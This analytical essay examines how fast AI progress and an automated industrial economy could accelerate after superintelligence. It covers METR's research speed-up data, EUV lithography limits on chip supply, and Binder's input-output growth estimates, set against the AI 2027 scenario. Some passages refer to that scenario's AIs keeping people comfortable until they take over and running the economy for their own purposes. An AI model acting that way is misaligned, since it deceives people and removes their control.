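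Cotra's own account of research gives a reason to doubt that progress will accelerate. If AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the present pace, it has to grow even faster to increase that pace. Whether it will depends on whether r, the returns to software research, is high enough. Davidson's simple model also gives about a year, but it assumes that the loop accelerates, so it does not confirm Cotra's assumption.

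### Other explanations for the acceleration

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous blogger's ongoing thread of short comments, argues that Anthropic may simply have caught up with a change that OpenAI had made earlier. The capability index for the whole industry began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time that OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's scores showed no such change in 2024 but showed a very similar one in late 2025. Nobody credited the first change to AI coding agents, which were not good enough then, so nostalgebraist asks why anyone should credit them with the second.

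Other evidence makes this plausible. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, and attributed it to reasoning models. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together also fits. But METR agrees that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Its 80% applies to October 2026 and rests on evidence that nostalgebraist hasn't seen. Another year of scores would help to decide between the two explanations, because Anthropic's progress should now settle at the new rate if it was only catching up, but keep getting faster if AI is responsible.

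The scores could also reflect one unusually good model. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a sudden jump with Claude Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, fits quite well. dprkay thinks progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and doubled only recently. This would mean a smaller average speed-up but a steeper recent rise, which favours Cotra's extrapolation more than METR's straight line does. The error bars are large enough that the whole pattern could be noise.

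A third objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power for training, but researchers also need chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have many more ideas would want proportionally more chips to test them. He uses a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI made labour four times as productive while compute stayed on its old path, progress would be about 2.1 times as fast. A 2.1-fold increase in both labour and compute would have the same effect. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%.

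He infers what Anthropic did from what it had reason to do, so his objection is only as strong as that inference. If he is right, AI can still speed up research, but that takes more experiment chips than METR's figures suggest.

### Whether AI can choose its own experiments

METR studied people working with AI, but the theory of a software feedback loop requires AI to do the research itself, including choosing what to try. The "signs of life" that Anthropic's researchers described may mean that AI will soon contribute more on its own, but we can't tell when from METR's estimate of the current pace.

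An AI that codes and runs experiments quickly can double the pace of a human team that chooses the experiments, yet achieve little when it has to choose them itself. As Brinsa points out, ten quick experiments can yield nothing worth keeping. METR's pilot with the training script also provides little evidence about how well AI chooses experiments, because people worked alongside the AI and could easily measure whether the script ran faster.

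This is a reason to doubt a straight-line extrapolation from today's speed-up to the SAR. Research taste may improve smoothly, as the AI Futures Model assumes, or it may be the last skill AI acquires. In the latter case, the speed-up would level off for a while once AI had taken over the engineering.

### From a twofold speed-up to a two-thousandfold one

On Cotra's assumptions, the 1.7-fold speed-up corresponds to a progress multiplier of at most about 2.4, because the multiplier counts only software progress. In AI 2027, the multiplier is 2,000 when superintelligence arrives. Going from 1 to 2,000 takes eleven doublings, and the present data cover about one and a quarter of them. These data can be used to test whether the loop has started and how steeply the multiplier rises at first.

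Davidson points out that some economists expected a shortage of computing power to cancel most of the benefit of extra research labour. If labour has grown much faster than before while compute has not, and progress has doubled, that view is wrong. But if Tadepalli is right that experiment compute also grew faster, the view could still be right. Davidson still thinks the shortage could slow research later, when AI labour is far more abundant relative to chips.

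The data do not show how far software can improve. The index consists of benchmarks, and Anthropic's models already score close to the maximum on a growing number of them. A superintelligence would presumably get nearly everything right on today's tests, and so would an AI a thousand times more capable, so their scores on the index would be almost the same. The trend also may not continue beyond human level, since people currently supply most of the judgement about what to try.

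Even if the loop does not accelerate, Davidson expects fully automated research to make AI progress two to three times as fast. That would be a large change by historical standards, but AI 2027 assumes a speedup hundreds of times larger at superintelligence. METR's findings make the faster outcome more likely than it seemed a year ago, but they don't rule out the slower one.

These results provide almost no evidence about physical work. METR measured how quickly models improve on well-specified tasks, which tells us very little about how quickly a superintelligence could build a factory. Chip supply is the only physical input directly relevant to these results. If Anthropic needed many more chips to turn extra ideas into progress, further acceleration will depend partly on how fast the industry can make them.

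## Supply-chain evidence: better chips and more of them

AI could ease a chip shortage by designing better chips and helping to make more of them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) treats each as a feedback loop, alongside a software loop. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over research at companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which builds the most advanced machines TSMC uses). Better chips make AI more capable, so it can design even better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots mine the materials, build the chip factories and run them. The extra chips support better AI, which designs better robots to build more factories.

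Both loops are reasons to expect faster progress than AI 2027's takeoff forecast projects. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrated on software because better chips take a long time to manufacture in large numbers. Their forecast holds computing power fixed, so any increase would make progress faster than they projected. The AI Futures Project's later model already includes ordinary growth in chips, so only the extra growth caused by AI would make progress faster than that model projects.

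### How long new computing power takes to arrive

The main delay in the software loop is the roughly three months it takes to train a new AI. The hardware loops are slower, but some hardware gains need no new factories.

| Source of extra computing power | New factories needed? | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Moving existing chips to AI research | No | Very little |
| A new chip design on existing production lines | No | Weeks to start; about 12 months to match the existing stock |
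| More chipmaking machines on a new production line | Sometimes | Over a year from delivery to chips in shops |
| New chip factories | Yes | Two to three years to build |

Davidson and colleagues give the delays for new designs. They infer the 12 months from Nvidia's AI chip revenue, which has doubled about once a year. Heise's *Lithography systems* gives the delay for new machines. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip industry, gave the construction time for factories when he spoke to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026.

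Moving chips to research is quick, but a company can do it only once. If research already uses a third of a company's chips, switching the rest to research triples the computing power available for it and leaves none for customers. Using research chips more efficiently adds nothing to the takeoff forecast, because the forecast's progress multipliers already account for reduced waste.

A better chip design can raise total computing power faster than continued production of the old one. Suppose that the industry makes as many chips in a year as already exist, and that AI designs a chip ten times as powerful as the old one. Six months after the production lines switch over, the industry has added half as many chips as it started with, each ten times as powerful, so total computing power is six times its original level. After eleven months it is about ten times that level, whereas with the old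 design it would not yet have doubled.

A tenfold better design is plausible for some uses. According to Patel, Nvidia's Blackwell chips run certain Chinese language models about twenty times as well as its earlier Hopper chips at one particular speed, although both use the same production process. Much of the difference comes from faster data transfer between chips. The average gain is presumably smaller, since this is one demanding task, but the example shows that designers can still improve chips a great deal without shrinking transistors.

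Davidson and colleagues also cite long-run data that favour better chips. Each doubling of total hardware research produced roughly five doublings of computation per dollar, a 32-fold rise. Some of that gain came from new production processes and physical experiments, so thinking alone would achieve less. They put the chance that a loop could keep accelerating by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These estimates leave out regulation and conflict, and they don't cover how soon a loop would start. A loop delayed by several years could eventually accelerate without affecting the first year after superintelligence.

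### What a tenfold rise in computing power adds

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that researchers would work 40% as fast with a tenth of the computing power. If the same relationship holds when computing power increases, so that research speed is proportional to computing power raised to the power of 0.4, then ten times as much would make researchers 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times as fast.

Their own polls suggest that this is too generous for human researchers, who have little use for more chips once they have enough for most of their ideas. Six AI safety researchers were asked how fast they would work with ten times the computing power, and their median answer was only 1.18 times as fast as now. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median was toward the upper end of the range from 1.2 to 2 times.

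Superintelligent researchers, by contrast, would be short of chips because they think faster. At thirty times human speed, even a tenfold rise in computing power would give them only a third as much per hour of thought as human researchers have now. The 40% estimate was about this kind of shortage, so 2.5 is a reasonable guess for them, though it rests on a handful of opinions.

The extra chips would arrive gradually, so the time saved depends on how long the research would have taken without them. The table applies the same rule to two growth rates. The first continues the recent yearly doubling of AI chips, and the second is roughly what a tenfold better design could achieve in its first year.

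| Time the research would take with a fixed stock of chips | If computing power doubles every year | If computing power grows tenfold every year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.6 months | 4.9 months |
| 1 year | 10.6 months | 8.5 months |
| 2 years | 19 months | 14 months |
| 7 years | 3.9 years | 2.2 years |

The scenario takes six months to get from the first superintelligence to a "wildly superintelligent" one, and its progress multiplier then takes about seven years to reach a million. Hardware hardly matters in the first case, because the research is over before many new chips arrive, but it saves years in the second. Chips are therefore most useful if the software loop is weak. The real savings would be somewhat larger than in the table, since extra chips can also train bigger models and run more copies of them.

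### The limit set by lithography machines

The case for a slow hardware loop rests mainly on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print the finest patterns on a chip. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them in quantity, and they cost $300 million to $400 million each.

Patel calculates that making enough of Nvidia's Rubin chips each year to fill a one-gigawatt data centre takes about 3.5 EUV machines. Those chips require about 55,000 wafers made with the most advanced process, 6,000 made with an older one and 170,000 wafers of memory. Together, the wafers must pass through an EUV machine about two million times. One machine can process about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it handles about 590,000 passes a year.

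Patel estimated in March 2026 that the industry had 250 to 300 machines and would have about 700 by the end of the decade. If all 700 made AI chips, they could supply about 200 gigawatts of new computing power a year. This is an upper limit, since phones and personal computers need some of that capacity.

Judging by ASML's figures, this seems about right, or slightly low. ASML's *Financial performance* records sales of 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025. In July 2026, ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at about 65 that year, planned 30% more for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Both increases together would bring capacity to about 110 machines in 2028, whereas Patel had expected just over 100 by 2030. If production stayed at 110 after that, the industry would have 730 to 780 machines by the end of 2030, enough for about 210 to 220 gigawatts a year. If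 production kept growing by 30% a year, the limit would be about 250 gigawatts a year.

Demand has since grown. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that ASML now expects its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand, and that it began building a second large campus in September. Patel's calculation also leaves out improvements to the machines. Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026) reports that the leading chipmakers have agreed on a change that could raise the output of ASML's newest machines by 40%.

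Even so, Patel's estimate implies that the number of machines will grow by only about 20% a year. The number of AI chips has grown much faster, partly because chipmakers moved capacity away from phones and computers, but Patel thinks there is little left to move. If he is right, computing power cannot keep doubling every year for long unless designs or machines improve.

ASML could not simply triple its production. Each machine has about 18 mirrors, which the German company Zeiss makes from extremely thin layers of metal. Patel thinks fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work. The light comes from droplets of tin that a laser hits three times each. ASML assembles the machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on many planes, then rebuilds and tests it, which takes many months.

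Some of these obstacles would matter less to a superintelligence. Patel says that suppliers have held back partly because they do not believe demand forecasts, and a superintelligence could persuade them or place the orders itself. It could also train new specialists and find faults sooner, but it would still have to wait for parts and tests. In December 2027, the scenario's date for superintelligence, the industry would have about 400 to 450 machines, enough for about 115 to 130 gigawatts a year. The forecasts for 2030 describe what people would build, so they are a weak guide to how many machines a superintelligence could add by then.

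### Older production processes

Chipmakers can avoid EUV machines by using older processes. Dwarkesh Patel suggested that they could gain another 50 to 100 gigawatts by making 7-nanometre-generation chips this way. Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 does about a third as many calculations per second as the much newer B100 in the same number format.

Dylan Patel replied that the real disadvantage is much larger. A large AI model runs on hundreds of chips at once. Each older chip does less of the work, so more data has to travel between chips, which is far slower than moving it within one. Chipmakers can apply some new design ideas to the older process, but not all of them. Still, he thinks chipmakers might use the older process if computing power became valuable enough to justify the extra cost and electricity.

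ASML can make about 130 of its most advanced pre-EUV machines a year, twice its EUV capacity, and plans to increase both by the same percentages. Older processes could therefore add a useful amount of computing power, but current plans do not suggest that they would expand much faster than EUV production.

### Twenty years from self-improvement to takeoff

*Twenty Years from RSI (recursive self-improvement) to Takeoff* bases a much slower forecast on limits like these. It predicts that AI will automate the building of its own successors within a few years but remain a slow learner. The AI would think 100 to 1,000 times faster than a person, yet could learn a deep new skill only when its successor was trained, which takes weeks or months. Most of that time is spent on computation, so faster researchers would not help much. Only far more computing power would speed up training substantially,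 and the paper predicts that growth in computing power will slow sharply around 2032, when chips wear out or become obsolete almost as fast as factories replace them.

| Step | Time needed | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates the building of its successors | | 2028–2032 |
| AI makes robots useful for most kinds of work | 2 to 3 years | 2030–2034 |
| Existing industry converts to making robots | 3 to 5 years | 2034–2039 |
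| The robot industry doubles every year and grows a thousandfold | 10 years | 2044–2050 |

With a thousand times as much computing power, training a successor takes a thousandth of the time. AI could then do centuries of research in months and find whatever new learning method superintelligence requires.

Several readers commenting on the post thought the steps were too slow. One expected investors to pay for mass production of robots before they were profitable, as they have for data centres. The author replied that data centres existed before ChatGPT, but that spending reached a trillion dollars a year only some years after AI had proved profitable. Another reader noted that chips keep getting faster. The author replied that transistors no longer shrink much and that newer processes need more EUV passes per wafer. The point about transistors is fair, but the comparison between Hopper and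 Blackwell suggests that better designs can make up for some of the slowdown.

The author presents the twenty years as an upper bound and gives a 50% chance of takeoff by 2032. The author thinks a better learning method could appear at any time and would then improve very quickly because so many chips already exist. On the slow path, robots would have expanded industry a thousandfold before superintelligence arrived, so most of the physical change that AI 2027 places after superintelligence would already have happened. The post therefore supports a later start, but gives no reason to expect slow progress afterward.

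### Whether chips would hold back the robot economy

Robots need chips too, so a slow chip industry might also limit physical growth. According to one calculation, a fully automated economy could double about once a year. In an online discussion of this calculation, one commenter thought that doubling the production of advanced chips might be the hardest part of doubling the economy, though probably not hard enough to prevent fast growth. The person who made the calculation disagreed, because chips are a small share of the equipment an economy needs, and building more chip factories at once can make up for long construction times. But he had not studied chipmaking in detail, and accepted that the official statistics might obscure the problem by combining chipmaking with a larger industry.

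The commenter was not convinced that money could expand such a complicated industry quickly, and suggested that chips might become the limit at the fourth doubling instead of the first. Someone else proposed that EUV production might be hard to expand, but that it would be much easier to make more of the older kinds of chips.

A rough calculation supports the idea that chips would limit robot production only well after it passed the rate in AI 2027. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that a computer doing 10^15 calculations per second could probably match a human brain. A current server with eight AI chips does about thirty times that and draws about 12 kilowatts, so a gigawatt of servers could run 2.5 million robots around the clock. AI 2027's million robots a month would need about five gigawatts of new chips a year, a small part of what the industry could make by then. If the industry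 made 200 gigawatts of chips a year, they would limit production only at 500 million robots a year, more than five doublings above AI 2027's rate.

This depends heavily on Carlsmith's estimate, which spans four orders of magnitude. If a robot needed a hundred times as much computing power, even a million robots a month would take more than twice the 200-gigawatt limit. But many robots would do simple jobs that need much less computing power than a human brain provides, and AI software would presumably be far more efficient after superintelligence. So chips are unlikely to slow the first few doublings of the robot economy.

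### How many months hardware could save

In AI 2027, hardware would save very little time before superintelligence. Even if the superhuman AI researcher of August 2027 designed a better chip immediately, few of those chips would be in use by December. Ordinary growth in the chip supply would save perhaps a week or two of the nine months from automated coding to superintelligence.

After that, the time hardware saves depends on how fast software improves. If the next stage would take six months with a fixed stock of chips, hardware could shorten it by a few weeks, or by about a month with an excellent new design. If it would take two years, hardware could save five to ten months, mostly from late 2028 onward, once the new chips outnumbered the old. At today's construction speeds, factories that a superintelligence began building in December 2027 would open around 2030, too late to affect either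 case. The chip-production loop could speed up progress sooner only if factories could be built much faster.

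## Economic and engineering calculations: how fast factories could copy themselves

A new factory needs steel, concrete, machine tools and electricity, which come from other factories and power plants. If robots and computers did all the work, growth would depend mainly on how quickly all this machinery together could produce more of itself. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimated that speed in the 2026 article series *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

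### Binder's method

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to forecast how much steel America would need in 1950, and was within a couple of percentage points.

The latest detailed tables, for 2017, gave Binder 398 sectors. He added figures for how much equipment each sector owns and how fast it wears out. Then he replaced the workers with robots and computers, assumed that people consume nothing, and looked for the mix of industries that would grow fastest. Production methods stay as they were in 2017. In this economy, the output of every good has to cover three uses:

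output = goods used up in production + replacement of worn-out equipment + growth rate × equipment in use

The Von Neumann growth rate is the highest growth rate at which this balances for every good at once.

A toy economy with two industries, steel mills and machine shops, shows how this works. Both use the same kind of machine. In a mill, a machine makes 10 tonnes of steel a year. In a shop, it makes two new machines a year, each from 5 tonnes of steel. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

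A stock of 100 machines grows fastest with 50 in mills and 50 in shops. The mills make 500 tonnes of steel a year, exactly enough for the 100 machines that the shops can build. Ten machines wear out each year, so the stock grows at a rate of 0.9 a year. Since new machines go straight to work, it doubles in about nine months (ln 2 / 0.9 = 0.77 years). With 80 machines in mills and 20 in shops, the shops would build 40 machines a year while unused steel piled up. The growth rate would be 0.3 a year, and doubling would take 28 months.

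If each machine also needs a robot to operate it, and a robot takes a tenth as much steel and shop time to make as a machine, the growth rate falls to 1/1.1 − 0.1, or 0.81. If a robot took as much steel and shop time as a machine, the growth rate would be 1/2 − 0.1, or 0.4.

### Results for the American economy

In Binder's central case, the growth rate is 0.788 a year, which means a doubling in under 11 months. This assumes plants run around the clock, as in wartime, except when they stop for maintenance. The table shows how his estimate falls as he adds costs, and how much higher it would be if machines never stopped.

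| Costs included so far | Growth rate, wartime hours | Doubling time | Growth rate, no stops at all | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 0.85 | 10 months | 1.38 | 6 months |
| Robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 | 7 months |
| Poorer ores and costlier energy | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 | 7 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.95 | 9 months |
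| Consumption | 0.32 | 26 months | 0.57 | 15 months |

Consumption makes the largest difference. The last row assumes a planner who weighs what people consume now against what faster growth would give them later. If people instead consumed half the output, the economy would double about every 20 months.

Ore depletion matters little. As the economy grows severalfold, Binder expects copper mines to need two to three times as much equipment per tonne, and iron mines about one and a half times as much. Together these cut the growth rate by about 0.02. Oil is a bigger problem, because building four times as much capital as exists today would use up most of the remaining oil. If the economy switched entirely to solar power with batteries, at the prices expected in 2030, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.45, even before accounting for delays or consumption. The table includes a smaller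 adjustment for energy, so its lower rows are probably too optimistic for an economy that gives up fossil fuels.

The mix of industries would also be very different. Machinery would grow from 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to almost 20%. Robots would be only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. In Binder's figures, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computers lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18, although he thinks their small shares of output mean that even a rise this large would not matter much.

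### Why a six-week payback is not a six-week doubling

A mass-produced humanoid robot might cost $30,000. If it does the work of someone paid $30 an hour, it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of working around the clock. By Binder's figures, a $425,000 share of a data centre could do the thinking of about 30 people at once. At $30 an hour each, that would pay for itself in about three weeks (he says one week, but his numbers work out to three).

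Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar explain in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) why the number of robots would not double every six weeks even if each robot earned its own price in that time. The price of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, because the owner spreads the cost of the factory over perhaps ten years of production. If robots double every year, the factories have to double too, and each has to earn back its cost in about one year instead of ten. That makes that charge about ten times larger. Building a factory in weeks would also cost far more than building it in a year or two.

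Davidson and Hadshar start with a more expensive robot that pays for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years to allow for new factories, then shorten it to about a year or less because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the price. They put more weight on a second estimate, based on American manufacturing in 2022. Manufacturers produced about half as much value that year as their buildings and equipment were worth, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect better management by AI to cut this to about a year.

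AI 2027's car-factory comparison gives the same figure. Binder's method is much better, because it includes the mines, steelworks and power stations that supply the factory. But the three estimates are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar rely most on a method that they say Binder and a colleague suggested, and the AI Futures Project refers readers to Forethought's work, which it says it basically agrees with.

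### Converting today's economy

The growth rate of 0.788 applies only to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The American economy has plenty of shops, offices and houses but makes few of the machines that make other machines, so it is more like the toy economy with 80 machines in the mills.

In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder first looks at the problem in a simple form. Investors put a share s of national output into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything and grows at rate g. If each dollar of yearly output requires k dollars of capital, the automated sector matches the rest of the economy after

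ln(1 + gk/s) / g years.

This takes about five years if s is 13%, roughly the share America now invests in physical capital, and about twelve years if s is 0.1%. Investing 130 times less adds only seven years because the automated sector soon grows mostly from its own output.

He then simulates the change sector by sector while keeping people's consumption from falling. He measures progress by energy output, since every industry needs energy and its supply is slow to expand.

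| Assumptions | Energy output doubles after | Energy output quadruples after |
|---|---|---|
| Plants keep today's hours | 4.3 years | 6.2 years |
| Plants run around the clock | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Around the clock, with half-year construction delays and half of output saved | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |

The timeline begins when AI and robots can do every job. Growth is slow in the early years because existing factories have to produce the first machine tools and robots. By the third doubling, the economy is growing at nearly its maximum rate.

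This part of the calculation makes AI 2027 look fast. In the scenario, automated industry outgrows the human economy about two years after superintelligence, whereas Binder finds that energy output could not double within two years even if the economy reinvested everything it could. His simulation has about 20 million robots after four years. In AI 2027, factories are making a million robots a month at the end of the first year. If that rate doubles over the following year, they would make 17 million more that year, so the scenario would reach Binder's four-year total in about two years.

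AI 2027 also relies on the robot economy cannibalising human equipment at the start. Binder tested a version of this by letting his planner demolish buildings and machines and reuse the parts. Reuse saved a few months at most, even when the planner could recover an unrealistically large share of their value. People still need most of what exists, and most of the surplus is housing and other property of little use for building factories. The AI in AI 2027 keeps people comfortable until it takes over, so it faces the same limit.

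The supply of robot parts could also slow the start. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years. Factories that make precision reducers, the gears in a robot's joints, could currently supply only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. That is 30 times current humanoid production, but AI 2027 projects a rate of 12 million a year at the end of 2028. Epoch AI still considers 5 to 15 million humanoids a year plausible by 2030 if demand surges, a range that includes AI 2027's rate.

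With present technology, an automated economy could grow about as fast as AI 2027 says once it was under way, but it would take longer to get started. Even matching the scenario's dates would require superintelligence to improve on present methods or convert factories unusually quickly. AI 2027 assumes both, and its robot designs are generations ahead of today's. Progress faster than the scenario would require even better methods or even quicker conversion.

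### Ten times the output from human workers

Davidson and Hadshar divide what they call the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI speeds up the start by directing human workers, much as it does in AI 2027's special economic zones. In the second, robots replace the workers. In the third, very small machines build things at the atomic scale.

*The Industrial Explosion* estimates that the first stage could multiply physical output by about ten, and a summary of the paper says this could happen within a few years. AI could make each worker about twice as productive through constant individual advice. It could also bring every company up to the standard of the best, which the paper estimates produce three times as much as the average. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI could double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these gives twelve, which the paper rounds to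 ten.

This estimate is probably too high. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder cites data showing that in a typical industry, a plant better than 90% of its rivals produces only about 50% more than the average from the same inputs. He thinks AI could close about a third of that gap, because the rest reflects things like pricing and location. On that basis, better management would multiply output by less than 1.2 instead of 3, and the total multiplier would be under five. Twice as many workers would also need machines to work with. They could run existing machines for more hours, but Binder's table of results suggests that running a machine nonstop would only roughly double its output.

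But even a twofold or threefold gain in the first year would help a great deal, because the conversion is slowest before there are many robots. A superintelligence could start directing people before robot factories are built.

### How robot growth could accelerate

In the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double about once a year at first, then faster as robots become easier to make. They looked at how much total production had to grow in other industries before costs halved, and concluded that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

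Historically, the growth rate of the economy as a whole has doubled with about every three doublings in the economy's size. If robots follow the same pattern and their first doubling takes a year, each later doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the one before. Their number then grows a thousandfold in 4.4 years, instead of the ten years it would take at a constant growth rate. It would take two years if the growth rate doubled with every doubling of the robots, and almost six if it doubled with every five.

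The calculation assumes that halving the cost of a machine doubles how fast machines can multiply. Binder's historical data contradict this. He repeated his calculation with American tables going back to 1947 and found that the maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since then. Manufacturers cut costs mainly by replacing workers with more equipment, which makes production cheaper when labour is expensive but slows the rate at which machines can copy themselves. A superintelligence could direct research at faster copying instead, but past cost reductions are a poor guide to how quickly it would succeed.

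### Faster growth with methods that already exist

The same history suggests a way to speed up growth without new technology. A 1947 steel mill might employ fifty workers where a modern one employs five, but it uses much less machinery per tonne of steel. If robots supply cheap labour, the old design is better. An automated economy could also do without offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. It could build cheap machines that wear out quickly, because making a machine last thirty years wastes materials when the economy doubles every year.

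Binder estimates that such changes would raise the growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. He is most confident about the gain from removing what only human workers need, which alone raises the rate to 0.88 after allowing for delays. The other gains depend on rough estimates, such as how cheaply engineers could build each kind of machine. Still, AI 2027's economy doubles every seven or eight months at its fastest, and it could do so using only production methods that people have already used.

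Construction delays become more important as growth speeds up. Suppose that machines could reproduce at a rate a if each new one started work immediately. If it starts work only after a delay of τ years, the actual growth rate g satisfies

g × e^(gτ) = a.

The table shows the effect of a three-month delay.

| Growth rate with no delay | Doubling time with no delay | Growth rate with a three-month delay | Doubling time with a three-month delay |
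|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 months | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 8 | 1 month | 3.4 | 2.4 months |
| 80 | 3 days | 8.8 | 4 weeks |

Machines a hundred times as productive make the economy grow only 13 times as fast. To get doubling times of weeks, a superintelligence would have to shorten construction and delivery as well as design better machines. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews could finish such projects in three to six months. Since builders add materials throughout the project, the average delay between adding materials and finishing the factory would be about half as long.

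### Energy payback time

New technology could raise the limit much further. Binder examined this for energy, which he considers the tightest constraint today. A power source's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce the energy used to build it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days.

Payback time limits growth because an economy that runs on such panels can't build new ones faster than the existing ones supply the energy for them. If the payback time is T, the growth rate is at most 1/T, and the energy supply takes at least 0.69 × T to double. For the panel with a ten-day payback time, the minimum doubling time is about a week, even if nothing else slows growth.

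Ordinary solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to survive decades outdoors. Binder designed a system to last only one year. Its panels are plastic films that robots would unroll and staple to the ground, and they weigh about 100 grams per square metre, slightly more than office paper. Iron-air batteries would store power for the night. The system would generate the energy used to build it, including the batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, in about ten days.

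The factories that make the parts also take energy to build. An aluminium smelter that runs for decades spreads this energy over so much metal that it hardly matters. But in an economy that doubles every 16 days, the average machine is only 23 days old, so the energy used to build it matters a lot. After including factories and processing delays, Binder finds that the energy supply could double every 9 to 23 days, depending on the design. If every step in the supply chain took twelve extra days for transport, the fastest doubling would still take at most about a month.

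This is an upper limit on speed, not a forecast. Nobody has made solar films of this kind at scale, and researchers have shown that the battery's catalyst works for hundreds of hours, but not that it lasts a year. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out after a few doublings of world energy use, though Binder expects engineers could extract iodine from seawater and design panels without caesium.

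Other industries could also limit growth. When Binder made energy free in a model of today's economy, the maximum growth rate rose only from 1.15 to 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel became the next constraint. He thinks robots and chips, which have much longer supply chains, could limit growth more than energy does, but he hasn't calculated by how much. So physics doesn't rule out an energy supply that doubles in weeks, but we don't know whether a whole economy could grow that fast.

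### Who would buy the output

One reader of Binder's series asked who would buy a car every other day. The reader argued that if people control the economy, it can grow only as fast as their demand does.

While the economy is growing at its maximum rate, though, most of its output is machinery sold to other factories. Investors in those factories still need to expect consumer demand eventually, but people could consume far more than they do now. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Consumer demand should therefore last for at least three doublings of output, which covers the whole period AI 2027 describes before the takeover.

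After that, growth would need another motive. One commenter suggested arms races and projects to remake the world, on which people could spend without limit. The reader replied that these were special cases, not ordinary economic growth. The race ending of AI 2027 is such a case, because two governments fear each other's weapons and the AIs that run the economy want it to grow for their own purposes.

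### Growth forecasts that assume less capable AI

Most economists expect much less growth from AI. In the best-known estimate, Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add about 1% to American GDP over ten years. Binder objects that Acemoglu essentially assumed AI would stay as capable as it was in 2023.

Acemoglu's estimate may be right for AI that helps with some office tasks, but it doesn't apply to a world where machines do all the work. In *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of economic theory, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even if people still did all the research. So economists who expect slow growth mostly disagree with AI 2027 about whether and when AI will be able to do everything, which the arrival of superintelligence would largely settle.

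A stronger objection is that automation might be only partial. If robots can do 19 jobs out of 20, the last job might limit overall output. Binder answers that workers displaced from the other 19 jobs could move to the remaining one, so output could grow twentyfold before labor ran short. This requires them to learn the job quickly, which is plausible for assembly work with AI instructions but not for every skilled trade.

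A fairer criticism of Binder's work came from someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with him. They thought his analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". In the input-output model, a planner directs investment to wherever it will bring the most growth. Real investors make mistakes and compete for the same machine tools, and some wait to see whether the robots work before investing.

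### Whether people and institutions would set the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that how fast AI's effects arrive will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* applies similar reasoning to robots. Waymo has working self-driving cars but will need years to replace most taxis, because factories and regulatory approval take time. The participant expects that going from a robot that can do everything a person can to 100 million or a billion of them will take 10 to 20 years. Binder's simulation, which leaves out most of these obstacles, reaches hundreds of millions in about eight years.

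Binder replies that slow adoption would only delay the explosion, and that a few years hardly matter when nobody knows whether AI will match human abilities in 2030 or 2050. This is a reasonable reply about when the explosion will happen, but it doesn't settle how fast the world would change after superintelligence, because a three-year delay would more than double the time AI 2027 allows for that change.

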